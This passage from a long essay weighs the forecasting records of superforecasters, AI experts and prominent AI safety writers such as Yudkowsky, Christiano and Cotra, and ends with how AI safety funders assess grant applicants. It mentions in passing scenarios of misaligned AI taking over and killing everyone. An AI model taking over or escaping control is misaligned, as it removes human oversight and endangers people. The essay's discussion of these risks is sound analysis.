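| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
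| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier contest with the same result, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Forecasts from Hypermind's superforecasters were the furthest below the actual benchmark scores. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

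The 2022 tournament provides only modest evidence that the experts were better forecasters of AI progress than the superforecasters. On each of four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes had much the same cause: language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. The combined evidence is therefore closer to that from a single question, between two and four to one.

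Experts predicted faster technological progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, and not only knowledge of AI. On the climate questions, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

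The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero and none was significant, so accuracy didn't show whose views on long-term risk to trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn. With 169 participants, the data can't rule out a weak correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy score also included questions about nuclear weapons and carbon capture, which makes it an imprecise measure of judgement about AI. The more worried group did better on the AI questions alone, but this compares two groups on what was nearly a single event.

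More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question is an odd test of accuracy because the answer depends on one famous person's opinion.

### The AI Digest survey

In late 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less.

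Participants were more like readers of an alignment forum than the general public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
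| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

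The median forecast was close on most benchmarks, but its accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and combining the two gave almost exactly the right answer.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could help an untrained person make such a weapon. All three ratings rose.

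The median forecast for revenue was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting value relied on OpenAI's revenue in August. By December, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the December figure, so the outdated starting value explains around two fifths of the error. The rest came from expecting too little growth, even though the forecasters were people who are sometimes accused of exaggerating AI's importance.

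They made the opposite mistake about public concern, perhaps because they assumed other people shared their worries. In the persuasion tournament, too, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were about AI in the long run.

Participants knew roughly how uncertain to be about most of these questions. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did.

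#### How the well-known participants did

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, came third. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts the number of participants at 413 and gives the ranks of three of the project's staff: Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. The project also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

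If ranks were random, these three staff members would all finish in the top 41 only about once in 1,100 tries. This is some of the most direct evidence that prominent people in AI safety forecast AI better than their less prominent colleagues. But forecasting AI is also their job, so their expertise may explain both their results and their fame. The list leaves out staff who kept their names private, including Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Epoch AI names Cotra and Wildeford as examples of participants with serious credentials, but doesn't say how many other well-known people did badly.

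The date of a forecast also affected its rank. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3 came out. All the questions covered the same year, so a person who guessed the overall pace of AI correctly could do well on many of them. A few more years of results would show whether the same forecasters stay near the top, as most superforecasters did in Tetlock's tournament.

Even the best participants made large errors. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. She still came third because most participants made errors at least as large.

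#### Timelines and scores

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

This makes sense if the two camps disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. Lifland expects AGI around the early 2030s, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much closer they think higher benchmark scores bring AI to doing real jobs. Both could therefore predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

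The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and those who expected human-level machines later than the median date of 2030 were about as accurate as the others. The AI Futures Project remarks that a naive reading of the forecasters' accuracy would put the world on track for 2030, but the same reasoning would support the later dates too.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is the project best placed to compare prominence with accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers sought out people whom policymakers would consult. Ten of the experts are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and 12 have appeared on TIME magazine's lists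 of the 100 most influential people in AI. The 76 computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations.

LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. The experts who responded differ somewhat from those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the group's forecasts.

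LEAP has not published a comparison of its members' accuracy by citations, seniority or fame. Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the most accurate members and see what else they believe. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the fourth survey, still describes this as future work.

When the results come, the TIME list will probably be too short to show much about whether status tracks accuracy. Comparing the 12 honourees with the other 327 experts would reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it were at least 0.8 standard deviations, more than four times the gap between groups in the persuasion tournament. Citations would provide a better test, because a correlation of about 0.3 between citations and accuracy would probably be detectable among the 76 computer scientists.

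#### Forecasts that events have overtaken

For now, LEAP's results show only how the groups did as a whole. Several of their forecasts were much too low. The outcomes in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
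|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts: 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | Experts: 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

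The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than forecasts about benchmarks. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none.

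Professional standing did little to prevent the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts came closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

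Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If he is right, the most famous people in AI were also among the most accurate over this period, the opposite of what Tetlock's work would suggest.

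There are reasons to discount this. Company leaders see unreleased models, so their statements may reflect private information that other famous people don't have. They also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so they would probably have made similar predictions even if progress had been slow. Anyone who always predicts rapid change will look accurate when everyone else is too cautious. Company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and essays, without giving probabilities, so nobody can score them the way LEAP scores its members.

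Superforecasters have since changed their views more than the experts have. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technologies. Experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters now expect AI to reach some milestones sooner than the experts do. If AGI arrives this century, their median date for it is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. (The question counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel's members say it has.)

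### Whether to defer to superforecasters about AI

Thomas Larsen, who came 16th in the AI Digest survey, started an online debate in 2026 by arguing that superforecasters' opinions about AI risk should have almost no effect on what other people believe. He gave four main reasons for deferring to someone and argued that none of them applies to superforecasters on this subject.

1. *They have a good record on the exact subject.* Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI benchmarks. Their skill at geopolitics doesn't count, because people who are sensible about one subject often have strange views about another.
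2. *Their field selects strongly for being right.* Mathematicians can check one another's proofs, so a surprising claim from a mathematician about mathematics deserves trust. Larsen thinks the selection of superforecasters is much weaker.
3. *They keep making good arguments.* If someone regularly changes your mind with arguments you can check, you can reasonably trust their conclusions when you can't follow every step. The few superforecasters Larsen had spoken to seemed sensible but knew little about AI.
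4. *They are honest and much cleverer than you.* He thinks that becoming a superforecaster shows no more intelligence than getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam.

The first ground has the most evidence. Steinhardt's contest, the persuasion tournament and LEAP all support Larsen's claim about benchmarks, and the revenue forecasts suggest that the problem extends beyond benchmarks. Larsen also noted that the leading names he recognised in the AI Digest survey were specialists in AI risk. He acknowledged that he was most likely to recognise such people, and that he didn't know whether any superforecasters had taken part. AI specialists and forecasters also overlap, since Wildeford is known for both kinds of work.

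Superforecasters may do better on AI when they know the subject well. Of the groups in LEAP, superforecasters expected AI to overtake top human forecasters soonest, by 2028, according to a summary that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes and disputes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026. This is one example, but it fits the view of another participant in the debate that the value of expertise depends on the question. Chess players are better than superforecasters at predicting the best move in a chess game, and superforecasters do well at geopolitics. Nobody knows where long-term forecasts about AI fall between the two.

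The same participant guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety workers could become superforecasters if they put in the time. If so, being a superforecaster is only weak evidence of who reasons best within the field. But the guess isn't based on data, and it reflects well on a community the participant belongs to.

#### The charge of circularity

Larsen's third ground for dismissing many superforecasters' arguments was that they relied on how rarely new technologies have caused extinctions. He thought this history was the wrong comparison because a superintelligent AI would be more like a new species than an ordinary technology. A critic replied that this was partly circular, because Larsen was using his own views about AI to decide what counts as good reasoning about AI, and then dismissing people who disagreed with him by that standard.

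Larsen accepted that he was relying on his own views but denied that this was a fault, because nobody can assess an argument without using their own judgement. He is right, and this is a reasonable way for one person to decide what to think, but it is more dangerous as a rule for a whole community. People tend to find an argument convincing when they already accept its assumptions, so a community that defers to whoever makes convincing arguments will often defer to people who agree with it, just as superforecasters who follow the rule will conclude that they should ignore Larsen.

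A former Metaculus employee supported Larsen, reporting that many of the professional forecasters they had questioned had never heard the main arguments for AI risk and weren't interested in them. This criticism is stronger than saying that the forecasters reason badly, because others can check it without first agreeing about AI. For example, seventeen superforecasters have published reviews of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on AI risk, so readers can see whether the reviewers understood it.

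#### How much the benchmark results should count

Larsen's critic agreed that the benchmark results counted against superforecasters, but asked how much. Predicting the effects of AI requires knowledge of regulation and business as well as technology, and nobody has a proven record in all of these. The critic proposed starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards that of the people who have been more accurate, depending on how closely the questions they got right resemble the question at issue. The critic thought revenue was a better test than benchmarks, and wanted someone to work through the mathematics.

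A simple version is possible. Suppose a reader begins with no preference between AI experts and superforecasters on the subject of AI risk. The reader takes the tournament's benchmark questions as evidence of four to one for the experts, which gives an 80% chance that the experts understand AI progress better. The reader also thinks there is a 30% chance that understanding progress makes someone a better judge of risk. If it doesn't, the reader is back at 50%. The chance that the experts are the better guide to risk is then:

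0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

Treating the four benchmark questions as independent, at 65 to 1, would raise this only to about 65%. Being certain that skill at predicting progress carries over to predicting risk would raise it to 80%. The result therefore depends more on whether the skill carries over than on the benchmark scores. The tournament found near-zero correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk, which give no sign that it does.

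Larsen also argued that people should defer less in general, because a group whose members keep adjusting towards each other produces fewer new ideas and its members end up with beliefs they can't explain. His critic shared the worry about copying but doubted that thinking for oneself would solve it, because a community also influences which arguments its members hear and find plausible. The critic suggested that people should argue for what they find convincing but make some allowance for other people's views when they act. A researcher could then argue in print for a 50% chance of catastrophe and plan her career around a lower figure, provided she tells readers which number is which.

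## The past predictions of prominent AI safety writers

Someone deciding what to believe about AI risk can also defer to a particular writer, such as Yudkowsky or Christiano. Few prominent writers have entered scored contests like the AI Digest survey. To judge the accuracy of the others, a reader has to read old essays, debates and bets, and decide what counts as a prediction.

### Why a writer's record is hard to score

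Much of what experts say about the future is too vague to score. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was "clearly on the horizon", and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). He also thought AI would probably overcome many of the obstacles to high-quality research during his career. His answer denied only that a proof was clearly coming, and he gave no date or probability. Someone who privately gave a proof a 1% chance and someone who gave it 30% could both have given that answer.

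Writers also disagree about what counts as a track record. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance had favored his view over Hanson's, and that people could earn a reputation by making bold statements that came true. A critic on LessWrong objected that only a long series of scored forecasts should be called a forecasting record. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the same critic had readily promoted a list of Yudkowsky's unscored misses. The critic answered, fairly, that when someone boasts of having been right, others can point out where they seem to have been wrong, but a list of misses doesn't show how often that person was wrong.

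Suppose a writer has made 60 important claims, 30 of which were right. An admirer could accurately list ten impressive hits and a critic ten embarrassing misses, but neither list would help a reader guess that the writer was right half the time.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. His main evidence was five claims by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident.

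| Yudkowsky's claim | When | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default | 1999 | It didn't arrive |
| His small team will build an AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | It didn't |
| A few programmers with little computing power could suddenly create an AI that takes over the world | 2008 | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
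| The arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Early 2010s | They relied on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers came to doubt |
| Theorems about rational choice tell us how advanced AI will behave | 2016 | Later analysis suggests that they tell us little or nothing |

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Only the nanotechnology claim and the 2001 claim have clearly failed, and they are the oldest. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. One critic compared citing them to digging up somebody's high-school essays. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembles his current one. That is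 a good reason to suspect a lasting tendency to overconfidence, but two cases from more than 20 years ago can't show how strong that tendency is now.

The 2008 claim is harder to grade. Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", and the companies that lead AI today look nothing like that. But the claim was also about suddenness, and AI may still start improving itself very quickly at some point. Garfinkel's critics also disputed his other verdicts, and one critic thought the argument from rational choice was probably right. The table contains two misses or five, depending on who grades it.

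Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He saw about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something, and he later wrote that he might drop the example about rational choice. He also admitted that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer. His list is enough to rebut the idea that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record, but not to show that his record is worse than that of colleagues whose old mailing-list posts Garfinkel didn't go through.

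The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people with cleaner records never made a big claim. Ngo would therefore rely on Yudkowsky to identify ideas worth taking seriously, but discount his probabilities. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original, but thought the community already takes AI risk seriously and now needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He added that the first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it to judge it well, or may have accepted it early because they were too easily convinced.

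Ngo also argued that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade, and he found this shift more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. It is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because people who moved out of deference add little to the case for Yudkowsky's views.

Ngo and Rohin Shah then disagreed about whether overconfidence matters in practice. Ngo thought that halving Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change a decision about a grant. Shah gave the counterexample of funding work to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing such a pandemic has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a lasting difference. If the risk from AI is 50%, the same work is 5,000 times as valuable. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, which would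 still make a tenfold difference. Ngo objected that anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also adopt his low opinion of what money can do about it. Even so, a donor choosing between causes needs accurate probabilities much more than a researcher looking for arguments to study does.

### The Olympiad disagreement

Events settled one disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, about when AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this annual contest, school students attempt six very hard problems, and about 8% of them win gold. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025. Christiano at first said less than 4%, then raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded both forecasts and said how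 much he would change his mind if he lost the bet, which was for credibility rather than money.

In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad's own coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Three former medallists gave an OpenAI system the same score. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

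Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Start with the odds that Yudkowsky, rather than Christiano, is the better guide to AI progress, then multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × (Yudkowsky's probability ÷ Christiano's probability)

For a reader who began with no preference, the two possible outcomes would have had these effects:

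| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | New odds | Chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 67% |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 48% |

A reader who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one. A reader who started from even odds would need to see Yudkowsky win five independent disagreements of this size to be more than 95% sure that he was the better guide. The result also depends on small differences between low probabilities. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, the gold medal would have moved even odds to four to one in Yudkowsky's favour.

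Even this update may be too large. Christiano first wrote that the winner's weight should change by these ratios, then moved the remark to a footnote because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. He said the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. If, as in the earlier superforecaster example, there is a 30% chance that judging AI progress well makes someone a better judge of AI risk, the chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide to risk rises only from 50% to 55%.

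Luck played a part too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 one had five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one. With a more typical set, the systems might have missed gold. Christiano had allowed for an easy year, and that possibility accounted for a large part of his 8%. He gave AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 neither system solved it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this, so the two can't be compared on it. Several AI systems got perfect scores a year later.

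Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely. Their Brier scores for this question were 0.71 and 0.85, and both would have had a better (lower) score if they had said 50%. Some less famous people did better. One LessWrong user said 30%, and in early 2022 another found a play-money market at 58% and bet it down to 40%. But the median date in one public forecast in July 2021 was 2043, so it would be easy to choose a crowd afterwards that made either man look good.

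Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement closer to their main dispute, over whether AI will transform the world gradually or all at once. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely than his own did that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first. They found no clear claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would resolve in time.

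### Writers who have checked their own forecasts

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario describing each year up to 2026. He reviews it with an interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He imagined "bureaucracies" of AI models working together, which resemble what developers now call agent scaffolding. The two also discuss events he predicted that didn't happen. Some events came sooner than he expected. For example, the scenario has AI playing the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system came close in 2022.

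Kokotajlo likes scenarios because people who argue about abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff" often talk past each other. A detailed story gives critics something to check. But without probabilities, they can't tell which details the author was confident about and which he or she added to fill out the story.

The same problem affects *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with others. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one reader said the grading was rigorous for benchmark and revenue figures but less rigorous for qualitative predictions. The AI Digest survey is a cleaner test of the same people because all participants answered the same questions. Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen ranked well overall. According to the AI Futures Project, both had their weakest results, relative to other participants, on a machine learning research benchmark, where they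 overestimated progress.

Ajeya Cotra comes closest to keeping a proper public record of her predictions. In January 2026, she made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Subject | Task with an 80% chance | Her verdict in August | Task with a 20% chance | Her verdict in August |
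|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
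| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

If Cotra's other verdicts stand, her Brier score will be between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the verdicts for the party, the four-minute video and the paper. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would average 0.16. So even though the predictions have dates and probabilities, three judgement calls could determine whether her score is excellent or mediocre. Cotra also graded the predictions herself, with help from two AI models that gave different verdicts on the party.

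Her errors have gone in both directions. She was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, but in 2026 AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Her software forecast shows how hard it is to correct such errors midway. METR, a research group where she now works, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In January the record was about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but her January forecast now looks closer than her March correction.

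Cotra's best-known forecast, a 2020 model of when AI would transform the world, did worse. It greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and several smaller errors pushed the result in the same direction. One commentator wondered whether getting the rate of algorithmic progress right would have helped, since social pressure might have led her to adjust other figures until the answer sounded reasonable. This is speculation, but it describes how a community's opinions could affect a forecast that appears to come from a calculation.

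### Sceptics by the same standard

If Yudkowsky's statements from 2008 count against him, Hanson's should count too, and on the claims selected here, Hanson's record is also mixed. Hanson doubted that a few insights could produce a sudden leap, and argued that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. Garfinkel thinks this view fits the past decade better than Yudkowsky's. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people write down facts and rules, which Garfinkel considers a clear dead end. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw anything like modern machine learning.

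People who doubted that AI would progress quickly have some clearer misses. In 2021, Alexander Wei predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that date he was leading the OpenAI team whose system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in July 2025 that he did not agree that machines that could solve Olympiad problems would be useful to research mathematicians. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Buzzard had also called the matter "a big open question", so how wrong he was depends on which of his two statements is judged.

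These misses are about the pace of progress, and someone can be wrong about that but right that AI will remain under control. Nobody has much of a record yet on risk itself. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits. Suppose a pessimist had given a 5% chance that AI would have killed everyone by now and a sceptic had given 0.2%. Human survival would then favour the sceptic by 0.998 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, which is even weaker evidence than the Olympiad result.

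### How much people defer

Garfinkel's best evidence that people defer to Yudkowsky is the reaction to "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's extinction as almost inevitable. The essay caused a stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much impact. He had also encountered the view that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment. Yudkowsky himself has often warned against too much deference.

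A strong reaction isn't necessarily a sign of deference, since people may have found it newsworthy that such a prominent figure had given up hope. But several of Garfinkel's opponents agreed with him that people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. One was Ngo, who thought "a bunch of people" did this. Another was a commenter who considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk between about 2004 and 2014. These are all impressions of what other people believe, and none includes a count.

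FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Their answers about the field's mistakes varied widely, but the most common themes included insularity, too little independent thought, and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was available. The sample may therefore have included more critics of the field's traditional views than a random one would.

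The experts also disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. If everyone in the field copied the same few people, their views would vary less. However, the interviewer had asked the experts to give their own views and, as far as possible, not defer to others, so their answers don't show how much they defer when they choose a research project or advise a newcomer.

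Ngo pointed out that how good a writer's record looks also depends on whether they publish the conclusion they reach on their own or first adjust it towards what their colleagues think. Adjusting usually makes a forecast less likely to be wrong, so a community that trusts whoever has the fewest misses may end up trusting people for judgments they partly took from others.

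## How funders judge people, and what predicts good grants

Funders have to predict whether an applicant will do something useful with the money. Most applicants for AI safety grants have never published a scored forecast or an essay that a critic could later grade, so funders have to judge them on other evidence.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator typically spots a promising person or organisation, talks to them and writes up the case for senior colleagues, who decide. Certain senior staff can also recommend grants from a small pool of money without the usual approval. Outside partners then do legal checks, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through. A researcher unknown to the staff therefore depends mostly on occasional open calls.

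Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, describes a first screening focused on the project's strategy and the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. A track record meant having run similar projects successfully or showing promise of doing so. For research projects, it meant having produced high-quality research, though applicants who hadn't could strengthen their case by naming experienced advisers. The published criteria don't mention whether an applicant's past claims about AI came true.

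It is hard to rate someone's strategic judgement without comparing it with your own. Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its general perspective would probably help them, though it also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research began by submitting a 300-word summary. The call listed 21 preferred research areas, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. This caution is understandable because results in those areas are especially hard to check, but it makes funding harder to get for an unknown person with an unorthodox idea.

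Sometimes applicants must be nominated to be considered. The research group FAR.AI has distributed a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant among other researchers. According to *Grantmaking*, the group had little time for evaluation, so it could consider only "researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record".

Grantees' results give Coefficient Giving one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on reputation. In the governance call, it preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once it had seen some results. However, the investigator who recommended a grant is usually the one who checks its results, and grantees don't have to write formal reports by default. Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest rules can require an investigator to withdraw, but they can't remove an investigator's wish to have been right about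 a grant.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $42,000. Most of the fund's managers did AI safety work themselves and judged applications part-time, on the theory that practitioners would have better opinions about the field than full-time grantmakers.

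Some of them also run the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. It favours people who have done valuable work before, but accepts newcomers who show other signs of ability.

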